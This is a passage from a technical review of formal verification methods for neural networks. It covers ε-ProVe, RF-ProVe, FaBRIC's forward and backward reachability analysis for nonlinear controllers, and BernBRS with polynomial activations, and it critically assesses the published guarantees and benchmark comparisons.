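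A box can pass and still contain unsafe inputs. If they fill 0.05% of it, 1,379 samples miss them about half the time.

On the two-input network above, ε-ProVe found 335 boxes in 0.4 seconds. They cover 78.5% of the domain, compared with an exact safe share of 79.1%. On the ACAS Xu network, it found 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds. They cover 97.5% of the domain, compared with a safe share of 99.25% estimated by sampling.

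A second guarantee concerns coverage. If the safe set divides into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, with k at least 3, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the set, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem also requires R > 1 − εᵈ, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. For five inputs and R = 0.995, ε must be above 0.34, which makes a side of length 3ε longer than the domain. The theorem therefore does not explain the good coverage on ACAS Xu.

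### RF-ProVe: boxes from random decision trees

ε-ProVe can return thousands of boxes because it always cuts in the middle. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, chooses its cuts from data:

1. Label 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them.
2. Train many small decision trees on random subsets of these inputs. Each tree makes up to five successive cuts, chosen to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.
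3. Collect every final box that contains only safe training inputs.
4. Draw n new inputs from each box and discard the box if any of them is unsafe. Skip this test if the box already contains n training inputs.
5. Stop when the remaining boxes cover the target share of the preimage, as estimated from 10,000 further samples.

Marzari and colleagues compared it with PREMAP and ε-ProVe. Each cell gives the number of regions, the estimated coverage of the preimage and the time:

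| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe needed far fewer regions than ε-ProVe, although ε-ProVe was faster on cart-pole and Lunarlander. On Dubinsrejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90%. PREMAP's regions contain no unsafe inputs, while up to 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's regions was unsafe. Removing the test in step 4 raised the unsafe share on Dubinsrejoin from 0.3% to 3.4%. The comparison did not include the faster version of PREMAP by Björklund and colleagues.

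RF-ProVe's formal guarantees are weaker than the paper suggests. A box that is less than 99.5% safe passes the test with probability below 0.1%, but this bound applies to each box separately, so among a thousand such boxes, one could be expected to pass. Reaching 99.9% confidence for 1,024 boxes together would take about 2,760 samples per box, twice as many as RF-ProVe uses.

For the boxes that skip the test, the safe training inputs are not the independent sample that Wilks's result requires, because the tree drew the boxes' boundaries around those inputs.

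The boxes can also overlap, so even if each box is at least 99.5% safe, it doesn't follow that at least 99.5% of their union is safe. Suppose two boxes of volume 1 share 90% of their volume, and 0.5% of each box is unsafe, all of it outside the overlap. Their union has a volume of 1.1, of which 0.01, or about 0.9%, is unsafe.

The coverage theorem requires far more training data than the experiments used. For cart-pole, which has four input dimensions, it requires more than 1.4 billion training samples at the published settings, but the experiment used 20,000. RF-ProVe's coverage is therefore an experimental result, as is the low unsafe share.

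### Why a share of volume is not a failure probability

Marzari and colleagues write that the violation rate can also be read as the probability of violating the property. This holds if inputs are drawn uniformly from I, but a controller in use mostly receives states that its own actions lead to. In the two-neuron example, 36% of the box is unsafe, but in use the network never fails if x₁ stays below 0 and always fails if x₁ stays above 0.5.

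The share also depends on which input set I the engineer chooses. If 80% of I is safe, doubling its volume by adding only safe states raises the share to 90% without changing how the network behaves in use.

The unsafe share of the input volume limits the failure probability if the inputs in use are not too concentrated. If no region is more than M times as likely as under uniform sampling, the failure probability is at most M times the unsafe share. But M grows quickly with the number of input variables. If each of eight variables stays in one half of its range and the inputs are uniform within that region, M is 2⁸ = 256. An unsafe share of 0.1% then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 25.6%.

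PREMAP's polytopes remain useful when the input distribution changes. Every input in them is safe, so under any distribution the failure probability is at most the probability that an input falls outside them. The boxes from ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe can contain unsafe inputs, so they don't guarantee this bound. In a box that is 99.5% safe by volume, the network could fail on most of the inputs that occur in use if those inputs are concentrated in the other 0.5%. An engineer would have to test the boxes again with samples from the real distribution.

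BaB-prob, a branch-and-bound verifier from 2025, is designed to work with an input distribution. It splits neurons, as PREMAP can, and uses the linear bounds in each part to bound the probability that the property holds there. Its guarantee still depends on the engineer supplying the right distribution.

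## Nonlinear systems: combining forward and backward analysis in FaBRIC

The cart, the double integrator and the linear ground robot of the third section have linear equations of motion, and each state leads to exactly one next state. A car that steers has nonlinear equations, because they multiply its forward speed by the sine and cosine of its heading. With wind or other disturbances, one state can lead to many next states. In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published a method for such systems called FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification). It analyses most of the time horizon forward from the starting states and the last few steps backward from the target.

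### States that may reach the target and states that must

FaBRIC assumes that the next state is

x′ = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F describes the physics, u is the output of a ReLU controller, δ is the length of a time step and ε is the disturbance, which can take any value in a known set E. A target then has two backward reachable sets. The **may set** contains every state from which at least one disturbance leads to the target. The **must set** contains every state from which all disturbances do.

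The cart from the third section has the controller ½ReLU(x). Suppose a disturbance also moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. For the target [−0.5, 0.5], the may set is [−0.6, 0.4] and the must set is [−0.4, 0.27]. From 0.35, which is only in the may set, the cart's next position is between 0.425 and 0.625. The cart may or may not land in the target, so a safety proof has to treat 0.35 as dangerous if the target is an obstacle, and a proof that the cart reaches a goal cannot count 0.35 as a success.

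Proving that a system avoids an obstacle therefore requires an over-approximation of the may set, and proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the must set. Akinwande and colleagues call these the outer set and the inner set. An over-approximation of the must set would not help with either proof. For example, the interval [−0.45, 0.3] contains the cart's must set, but it leaves out 0.35, from which the cart can hit an obstacle, and includes 0.3, from which it can miss a goal.

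An earlier outline of the method, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), made this mistake by defining both properties with the must set. Its optimization problem lets the solver choose the disturbance, so the solution already bounds the may set and only the definition needed correcting.

### Enclosing the physics between linear pieces

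A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables, so *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) replaces each nonlinear function with piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds.

For a function of one variable, the method first divides the interval wherever the curvature changes sign. Where the function curves upwards, chords between points on the graph lie above it and tangents lie below. Where it curves downwards, the reverse is true. For example, on the interval from 0 to π/2, a single chord lies up to 0.21 below sin θ, and using two chords that meet at the midpoint reduces the largest gap to 0.07.

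For several variables, the method places a grid over the domain and assigns a lower and an upper value to each grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates between the corners. To enclose a sum, it adds the values at each point. For a product such as v·cos θ, it finds the smallest and largest possible values in each grid cell, then gives each grid point the weakest bounds of the cells that meet there. These bounds can be loose, so the implementation uses a tighter standard formula for products of two variables where it can.

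Binary variables in the program encode which triangle the state is in. The simplest encoding uses one variable for each of the m triangles, but a compact one needs only about log₂ m.

### Outer sets: DRiPy

DRiPy (Domain Refinement with Polyhedral Enclosures) computes a box around the one-step may set of a target T. For each state variable xᵢ, it solves

minimize (then maximize) xᵢ over x, y, u and ε

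subject to  x + (y + u + ε)·δ ∈ T,
(x, y) lies in the enclosure of F,
u is the controller's output at x,
x ∈ D and ε ∈ E.

The mixed-integer encoding from the first section represents the controller exactly, so the looseness comes from enclosing the physics and from using boxes. The domain D initially covers every state where the engineer expects the system to operate, which usually makes the enclosure poor.

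DRiPy therefore uses each box as the domain for the next round, an idea taken from DRIP, the method for linear systems in the third section. Rebuilding the enclosure over a smaller domain tightens it even with the same number of pieces, as with the chords below the sine. In the experiments, DRiPy stopped when a round reduced the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

To go back several steps, DRiPy can work one step at a time, as BReach-LP does, or encode all the steps in one program. A system that rotates the plane by 45° at each step shows the difference. If the target is an axis-aligned square centered at the origin, the true set one step back is that square rotated by 45°, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has twice the area. Using that box as the next target doubles the area again. The true set two steps back is the original square, since a 90° rotation leaves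 it unchanged, so working one step at a time gives an approximation ratio of 4. A joint program for both steps finds the square exactly because it doesn't put a box around the intermediate states.

A joint program needs a copy of the controller and the enclosures for every step, so it quickly becomes hard to solve. A compromise, similar to ReBReach-LP, uses the single-step boxes as the domains in the joint program.

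### HyBReach-MILP and what its sets revealed

Rober and colleagues introduced the main earlier method for nonlinear systems, BReach-MILP, in their longer paper. Like BReach-LP, it first bounds the any-control set. It then encloses the system's dynamics again over that smaller region. A hybrid version adds a joint calculation after every few single steps. Akinwande and colleagues call their baseline HyBReach-MILP.

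Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a nonlinear version of their ground robot, whose network outputs a speed and a heading. None of the boxes computed over nine steps touched the starting set, so the robot was provably safe from there. But the boxes drifted steadily to the right of the obstacle, on the side the robot should have been leaving. Simulations confirmed that from some of these positions the robot turned around and drove into the obstacle.

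This happened because the training data represented headings as angles from 0 to 2π, both of which point right. The network learned to output headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output π, which points left. Rober and colleagues note that with headings from −π to π, the fault would have appeared on the left of the obstacle, where the robot starts, and the system would have been unsafe.

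### Three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues adapted three systems from an annual verification competition:

- **TORA** is an oscillating cart with four state variables. Its controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons.
- **The unicycle** is a simple car model whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.
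- **Attitude control** concerns a rotating rigid body with three variables for orientation and three for rotation rates. The equations multiply up to three of these variables together. The controllers have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons.

All the controllers learned to imitate a model predictive controller. For the medium-sized controllers, the table gives the volume of the outer box five steps before the unsafe set, with the computing time in brackets.

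| System | Whole domain | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 3,617 | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle | 7,238 | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude | 592,704 | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

With refinement, DRiPy's boxes were over 40 times smaller by volume than HyBReach-MILP's on the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on attitude control, for all three controller sizes. Because the attitude control boxes have six dimensions, a 2,900-fold difference in volume corresponds to sides that are on average 3.8 times shorter.

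Some of DRiPy's advantage comes from time limits. Each solver call was limited to 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on the two harder systems. The solver then returns the best bound it has proved, which is valid but can be very loose. For attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63% of the domain. Akinwande and colleagues also had to give it coarser bounds on the physics for this system, because otherwise it timed out. On TORA, where every method finished within ten seconds, HyBReach-MILP's box was smaller than DRiPy's unrefined box. HyBReach-MILP's description of the physics is more precise but takes longer to solve, so DRiPy gains by using a cruder description and improving it over several rounds.

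DRiPy's own boxes may still be loose. For attitude control, the refined box has about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe set. The true may set could also be larger than the unsafe set, but Akinwande and colleagues do not estimate its volume, so the approximation ratio is unknown.

Controller size had surprisingly little effect on running time. On the unicycle, quadrupling the number of neurons increased the time for one round from 61 to 101 seconds. The refined calculation took 1,898 seconds for the small controller, 125 for the medium one and 1,611 for the large one, because the medium one needed far fewer rounds. At these sizes, the physics seems to cause more of the difficulty than the network.

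### Inner sets: propose a box, then certify it

A solver can find an outer set by minimizing and maximizing each variable. An inner set is harder to compute because every state in it has to reach the goal under every disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues propose a box inside the outer set and run a forward over-approximation from it. If the resulting set lies entirely within the goal, the box is a certified inner set. They describe three ways to choose the box:

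- **SHARP** shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate scaling factor for each dimension. It runs a forward analysis on each candidate to find the largest factors that work.
- **CRISP** samples points throughout the outer box and finds which of them always reach the goal. It then looks for the largest box inside the convex hull of those points.
- **CLEAN** looks for the largest box that contains none of the points that failed. This suits must sets with holes or dents, but the program needs binary variables for every failed point.

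CRISP and CLEAN use samples, which cannot rule out a failure at an unsampled point, so both methods still need the forward check. A box that fails the check becomes the region to search in the next round.

For the cart, the outer box is [−0.6, 0.4], centred at −0.1. SHARP's box has to keep that centre, so even with an exact forward check it can be no larger than [−0.4, 0.2], which covers 90% of the must set. CRISP can move the centre, so with enough samples it could cover almost all of the must set.

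The baseline for inner sets is *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026). It picks a state that reaches the goal and uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that might not. Every state closer than that must reach the goal, which gives a cube around the chosen state. Over-approximating the dynamics can only add possible failures, so it can only shrink the cube. In the original demonstration on a two-dimensional robot over seven steps, 25 cubes per step covered 80% to 96% of each true set, and the whole calculation took 13 minutes.

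Akinwande and colleagues compared the methods over five steps. The table again covers the medium-sized controllers and gives the volume of each inner box as a share of the goal's volume.

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 0.40% (33 s) | 0.012% (7 s) | 0.24% (9 s) | 0.0015% (7 s) |
| Unicycle | zero volume (1,524 s) | 0.59% (126 s) | 3.4% (117 s) | 1.5% (36 s) |
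| Attitude | failed | 0.013% (18,528 s) | 0.067% (5,724 s) | 0.045% (14,280 s) |

BURNS found the largest box on TORA, 1.2 to 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's depending on the controller, but it produced no usable set on the other two systems. On attitude control, it had trouble finding starting points because it samples the whole six-dimensional domain, where few states reach the goal. Akinwande and colleagues tried up to 50 million samples before running out of memory. CRISP and CLEAN avoid most of this search by sampling only inside the outer box.

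This comparison is a limited test of BURNS. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper, limited each solver call to ten minutes and reported the best of ten attempts. A call that timed out may have proved only a radius of zero, which could explain the empty results on the unicycle. BURNS normally returns the union of many cubes, which could cover much more than the best single cube. Akinwande and colleagues call its sets uncertified because no separate forward check follows, but Sidrane and Tumova prove that the method is sound.

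*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) had already computed inner sets for nonlinear systems using constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose factors must also satisfy linear equations. BURNS was therefore not the only earlier option either, although Akinwande and colleagues say it was.

CLEAN's tiny box on TORA may result from maximizing the sum of the box's side lengths instead of its volume, which both CRISP and CLEAN do to keep the optimization simple. By that measure, a box with sides 1 and 0.01 scores higher than one with sides 0.5 and 0.5, although it has only 1/25 of the area. CLEAN only has to avoid the failed samples, so it can return a long, thin box that fits between them.

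### Where the two directions meet

FaBRIC divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps, then checks the sets at step F, where the two analyses meet.

To show that a system reaches a goal, the forward set at step F has to lie inside the inner set computed B steps back. Every path is then in the goal at step T. This is stricter than necessary, because a system can also satisfy a reach property if its paths reach the goal at different times.

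To show that a system avoids an obstacle, FaBRIC checks that no forward set from step 0 to step F overlaps the obstacle. It also checks that the forward set at step F does not overlap the obstacle's j-step outer set for any j from 1 to B. If a path hit the obstacle j steps after step F, its state at step F would be in the j-step outer set, which the second check rules out. Checking only the B-step outer set would miss collisions fewer than B steps after step F.

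The outer sets cover only paths that stay in the domain D, and the published unicycle problem does not quite meet this condition. Its domain includes speeds from −1 to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. The forward analysis does not require the car to stay in D, so the proof can still be valid if the car has slowed to 1 or less by step F and stays in D afterwards.

Other researchers had already combined forward and backward analysis for linear systems. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues that uses both to narrow the domain. FaBRIC extends the combination to nonlinear systems and to inner sets.

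### When the backward steps save time

The experiments used mostly forward steps, with 15 forward and 5 backward for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues expected backward steps to take longer, since each one includes the forward problem in its constraints. The backward part used DRiPy for obstacles and CRISP for goals. The baseline used the forward method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* for the whole horizon. Times are in seconds, and the last column gives the total for the two FaBRIC runs.

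| System and controller | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
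| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On TORA, the forward analysis takes at most a few seconds, so preparing the backward analysis takes more time than it saves. On the unicycle, FaBRIC was 4 to 8 times faster for each property. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for the obstacle but up to 1.5 times slower for the goal, where finding an inner set requires repeated forward checks.

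The last column gives a fairer comparison for an engineer who needs both guarantees. One forward analysis can check the goal and the obstacle together, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward run for each because it uses the must set for the goal and the may set for the obstacle. Its speedup on the unicycle then falls to between 2.2 and 3.7 times, and on attitude control it takes about twice as long as forward analysis. FaBRIC's two runs appear to include the same forward steps, so sharing that work should reduce its total times.

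In the unicycle example, FaBRIC analyzed only three of the 50 steps backward, yet the time for each property fell by more than three quarters. Forward boxes tend to grow over time, which makes the last steps the hardest, whereas the backward analysis starts from a fixed target. But the division into joint programs may also matter. FaBRIC's forward part used four joint programs of ten steps and one of seven. If the forward-only run ended with a joint program of ten steps, shortening that program could account for some of the gain. A forward-only run that treated the last three steps separately would distinguish the two effects, but Akinwande and colleagues report no such test. They also leave how to choose F and B to future work.

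These experiments measure speed on problems that forward analysis can also solve. They don't include a case like the ground robot in the third section, which forward analysis could not certify. Backward steps might be worthwhile in such a case even if they were slower.

Forward methods have also become much faster since. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, a forward-only verifier that replaces the mixed-integer programs with bound propagation on a graphics processor. It encloses each part of the physics between two linear functions and splits the enclosures or the neurons when the bounds are too loose. On a version of the unicycle problem, the forward method that FaBRIC uses took 3,941 seconds, CLIPPER took 79 and CORA took 13. The controllers and goals differ from those in the FaBRIC tests, so the times are not directly comparable, but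 these speed-ups of about 50 and 300 times are far larger than FaBRIC's. FaBRIC could use a faster forward method for its forward steps. The backward steps would then take up most of the running time, and they would need a similar speed-up to remain worthwhile on problems like this one.

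## BernBRS: larger networks with polynomial activations, a simulated robot and a distilled transformer block

FaBRIC and the methods before it take the network as given. BernBRS, which Albool and Shoukry published in November 2026, requires a network whose activation functions are polynomials written in a form that is easy to bound. They applied it to image classifiers, a simulated running robot and part of a language model.

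### Activations bounded by their own coefficients

In Bernstein form, a polynomial of degree n on the interval [l, u] is

σ(z) = Σ cₖ · C(n, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,  with t = (z − l)/(u − l),

where k runs from 0 to n and C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factors that multiply the coefficients cₖ are never negative on the interval and always add up to 1. The value σ(z) is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

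*DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023), the paper that introduced these networks, gives an example. On [0, 1], the polynomial x³ + x² − x + 1 has the Bernstein coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, so its values lie between 2/3 and 2. The true minimum is about 0.81. A short calculation gives the coefficients for any smaller interval, where the bounds are usually tighter. On [0.6, 0.8], the coefficients are 0.976, 1.061, 1.184 and 1.352, and the smallest and largest are the polynomial's exact minimum and maximum. The coefficients also increase from left to right, which proves that the polynomial increases on this interval.

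Training adjusts the polynomial coefficients along with the weights, so every neuron learns its own activation function. Khedr and Shoukry wanted to move some of the verification work into training. Tracking each neuron's interval adds 0.2 to 5 times the normal training time, depending on the polynomial degree and network size.

### One region, forward and backward

BernBRS keeps a queue of regions, which Albool and Shoukry call activation patterns. Each region consists of a box of inputs and an interval for every neuron's pre-activation. The algorithm bounds the outputs over a region, uses the output constraint to shrink the region, and repeats both steps a few times before deciding whether to split it.

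One can follow these steps by hand on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its pre-activations are z₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, both neurons have the activation z², and the output is y = 2z₁² + z₂². The target set is y ≤ 2, and its preimage covers 31.8% of the input square.

**Forward bounds.** Both pre-activations lie between 0 and 2, where z² has the coefficients 0, 0 and 4. BernBRS draws a line through the first and last coefficients, here with slope 2, and finds how far it must shift the line up and down to enclose the activation. Comparing the coefficients of z² with those of the line gives valid shifts without any search. Doing this separately on each half of the interval gives tighter ones, here 2z − 1 ≤ z² ≤ 2z. Substituting these bounds into the output, as CROWN does, gives

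7x₁ + 5x₂ − 3 ≤ y ≤ 7x₁ + 5x₂.

Every input with 7x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 2 is therefore in the preimage, but these inputs make up only 18% of it.

**Backward contraction.** Suppose a layer computes z = Σ wₖaₖ + b, and z has to lie between l and u. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values that all the other terms of the sum can reach together. Then

l − b − M ≤ wₖaₖ ≤ u − b − m.

Dividing by wₖ gives an interval for aₖ, with its ends swapped if wₖ is negative. In the example, y = 2a₁ + a₂ must be at most 2, and neither activation can be negative. So 2a₁ ≤ 2 − 0, which gives a₁ ≤ 1, and similarly a₂ ≤ 2. Before this step, the upper bound on each was 4.

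These limits have to pass back through the activation. If the coefficients never decrease over the interval, neither does the activation, and bisection can invert it. To find the largest z₂ with z₂² ≤ 2, the algorithm starts from [0, 2] and repeatedly keeps the half that contains the crossing point. After five halvings, the bracket is [1.375, 1.4375]. BernBRS uses the outer end, 1.4375, which is safe because it is slightly above √2. The experiments use 60 halvings, which makes the excess negligible. The same steps work for activations that never increase. If the coefficients do not prove that a neuron's activation is monotone, the neuron keeps its old interval.

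The limits are now z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1.414. Applying the interval formula to the first layer gives 1.5x₁ ≤ 1 and 1.5x₂ ≤ 1.414, so the input box shrinks to x₁ ≤ 0.67 and x₂ ≤ 0.94. A second forward pass relaxes the activations over these shorter intervals, and the inner set grows from 18% to 54% of the preimage. The outer set's approximation ratio stays between 1.1 and 1.2.

Forets and Schilling had already passed intervals forward and backward through a small sigmoid network. BernBRS adds linear bounds and splitting. Its contraction step, like relaxed clipping, may not narrow anything when many terms matter equally, which can happen in a wide layer.

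BernBRS classifies each region using linear bounds L(x) ≤ Hf(x) ≤ U(x), where the target is Hf(x) ≤ h. If every upper bound is at most its entry in h throughout the region, the region is inside the preimage. If some lower bound exceeds its entry in h throughout the region, the region is outside, and BernBRS discards it. Otherwise the region is undecided, and BernBRS splits it. When the budget runs out, the linear bounds give inner and outer approximations of the preimage within each undecided region, as in PREMAP.

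### Where the looseness comes from

The two lines that enclose each activation have the same slope, so the final bounds L and U also have the same slopes and differ by a constant. Albool and Shoukry prove that this constant, the gap, is exactly

U(x) − L(x) = Σ |Λⱼ|·βⱼ,

summed over all the neurons in the network. Here βⱼ is the vertical distance between neuron j's two lines, and Λⱼ is the coefficient that its activation has in the output bound. In the example, the first pass has a gap of 3, of which the first neuron contributes 2·1 and the second 1·1. After the contraction, the gap is 1, and each neuron contributes 0.5.

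BernBRS uses the identity to compare splits. Halving a neuron's interval divides β by about four, because the distance between the lines grows with the square of the interval's width. Splitting that neuron should therefore remove about three quarters of its contribution. Halving an input's range narrows the intervals of many neurons a little, so BernBRS adds up the estimated reductions over all of them. In the example, the best neuron split would remove about 0.38 of the gap, while halving x₂ would remove about 0.47, so BernBRS halves x₂.

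Unlike a ReLU, a polynomial activation stays curved on even the shortest interval, so splitting a Bernstein network reduces the gap quickly but usually cannot eliminate it.

### Splitting many neurons at once

Splitting inputs becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. Halving a neuron's interval leaves almost all input points in one half, because a weighted sum of many independent inputs rarely comes near its extremes. For a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs and random normal weights, about 99.99% of the input volume lies within the middle tenth of the neuron's interval.

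BernBRS uses this concentration to restrict many neurons at once. It samples the region, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each pre-activation, and defines a central interval of four standard deviations on either side of the mean. It ranks the neurons by how much splitting them should reduce the gap and selects the top neurons that together account for 80% of the total expected reduction. It then keeps only those whose central interval is less than half as wide as their full interval.

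The split then proceeds one neuron at a time. The inputs that put the first neuron below or above its central interval form two small regions. Among the remaining inputs, those that put the second neuron below or above its central interval form two more, and so on. The last region contains the inputs that keep every chosen neuron in its central interval. Splitting p neurons therefore gives at most 2p + 1 regions, or 801 for 400 neurons, whereas dividing each neuron's interval into three independently could give 3⁴⁰⁰.

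Restricting a neuron to the middle tenth of its interval reduces its β about a hundredfold, compared with fourfold for halving the interval. Each of the small outer regions should contain about 0.003% of the volume. With 400 neurons, these regions add up to about 2.5% of the volume, so little would be lost by leaving them all undecided. As in PREMAP, the samples only guide the search.

### Image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters

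Albool and Shoukry first checked BernBRS on random two-input networks, where a fine grid shows the true preimage. In 859 runs, no sampled point contradicted either set.

The larger test used fully connected classifiers with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each input domain was a box around a test image in which every pixel could vary. An output was in the target if the correct label's lead over its rivals was above the median lead over the box, so the preimage filled about half the box.

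The paper's outer ratio divides the volume of the true preimage by that of the outer set, so the approximation ratio is its inverse. Returning the whole box gives an approximation ratio of about 2. Each table cell gives the share of the preimage inside the inner set, followed by the approximation ratio of the outer set. The values come from averages over three images. The depth tests use networks 100 neurons wide and let each pixel vary by 0.02. The width tests use four layers and let each pixel vary by 8/255, or about 0.03.

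| Training and data | 2 layers | 4 layers | 100 wide | 500 wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited slopes, MNIST | 85%, 1.18 | 74%, 1.27 | 63%, 1.40 | 48%, 1.60 |
| Limited slopes, GTSRB | 73%, 1.19 | 61%, 1.33 | 43%, 1.49 | 37%, 1.56 |
| Limited slopes, CIFAR-10 | 80%, 1.17 | 77%, 1.23 | 65%, 1.35 | 48%, 1.47 |
| Certified training, MNIST | 84%, 1.11 | 80%, 1.14 | 70%, 1.21 | 14%, 1.82 |
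| Certified training, GTSRB | 45%, 1.48 | 38%, 1.53 | 16%, 1.74 | 6%, 1.86 |
| Certified training, CIFAR-10 | 43%, 1.53 | 45%, 1.55 | 25%, 1.75 | 2%, 1.97 |

The bounds become looser as the networks get wider and, in almost every case, as they get deeper. Every run had the same budget of 400 regions for splitting, so a larger budget might recover some of the lost tightness. The longest run took just under three minutes.

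The training method matters as much as the size. "Limited slopes" means that every activation increases, with a slope between 0.025 and 0.4, and that the weight matrices between hidden layers cannot stretch some directions much more than others. BernBRS can therefore invert every neuron from the start. Certified training instead penalizes loose output bounds around the training images, which should also help. But for the networks 500 neurons wide, this training used boxes with a radius of only 0.001, about 30 times smaller than in the test, which may explain the poor results. For the widest CIFAR-10 network, BernBRS barely narrowed down the preimage.

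The baseline was the CROWN-based method of Rober and colleagues, which Albool and Shoukry adapted to Bernstein activations and extended to inner sets. It had about as much time as BernBRS and made a median of 4,095 splits, but its inner set was empty in all 108 runs and its outer set was the whole box in 105. It splits only the inputs, and each image has 784 or 3,072 of them, so the comparison mostly shows that input splitting works poorly in high dimensions.

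The published versions of PREMAP and INVPROP don't cover Bernstein activations, so Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with them. They could have trained a ReLU network to the same accuracy and run PREMAP on it. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the polynomial activations and how much from the joint splits, which might also work with ReLUs.

The problem is smaller than the parameter count suggests. The network with 2.3 million parameters has 2,000 hidden neurons, and two thirds of its parameters are weights from the pixels to the first layer. The classifiers are also weak on photographs, and the least accurate CIFAR-10 network classifies 48.2% of images correctly.

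### A robot that falls over

HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Seventeen numbers describe its state, and the controller sets six motor commands every 0.05 seconds. Albool and Shoukry used reinforcement learning to train a controller with one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons, and penalized loose bounds on its actions. The robot fell in 8 of 50 test runs. For five of those falls, they asked which earlier states lead to a forward tilt of at least 1 radian (57°).

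BernBRS cannot analyse the simulator, so Albool and Shoukry approximated each simulator step by a linear formula that is accurate near the recorded path. They merged the formulas and copies of the controller into one network, as Kotha and colleagues did for the double integrator. Extra neurons carry the state forward, using evenly spaced coefficients so that their Bernstein activations return the input unchanged. The network for twenty steps, or one second of motion, has 40 layers and 3,360 neurons.

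They analysed two boxes around the recorded state for each fall and each number of steps from 1 to 20, which makes 200 runs. In the wider box, the tilt can vary by 0.16 radians, the height by 8 cm and the forward speed by 1.6 m/s, in each direction. All the runs took 12.4 hours of GPU time in total. The baseline did not overtake BernBRS in any of 185 boxes, even with somewhat more time.

Almost all the splits (99.6%) were input splits. Under Albool and Shoukry's formula, a first-layer neuron's central interval can be narrow enough for a joint split only if the neuron has more than 21 inputs, and the robot's network has 17. The robot experiment therefore tests BernBRS on a deep network but hardly tests joint splits.

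The certificates cover the trained controller together with the linear model, but not the simulator, where a foot can touch the ground earlier or later than on the recorded path and abruptly change the motion. Some states in the linear model reach values of about a million, which no robot could reach, so parts of the boxes must be far outside the range where the model is accurate. Albool and Shoukry replayed sampled states from the inner sets in MuJoCo but do not report how many led to a fall.

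### One word in a sentence

A transformer represents each word of a sentence as a vector and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block uses attention to combine information from different words. TinyBERT is a small transformer with four blocks. Albool and Shoukry trained it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

They left TinyBERT's first three blocks unchanged and trained a Bernstein network, the student, to imitate the last block and the classifier after it, a technique called distillation. The student has three attention heads instead of twelve, and a polynomial replaces the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The student gives the same answer as TinyBERT on 99.2% of 872 test sentences.

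The analysis lets one word's vector vary and keeps the others fixed, which leaves 312 inputs. Attention still multiplies two varying quantities, but a product is a difference of two squares:

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

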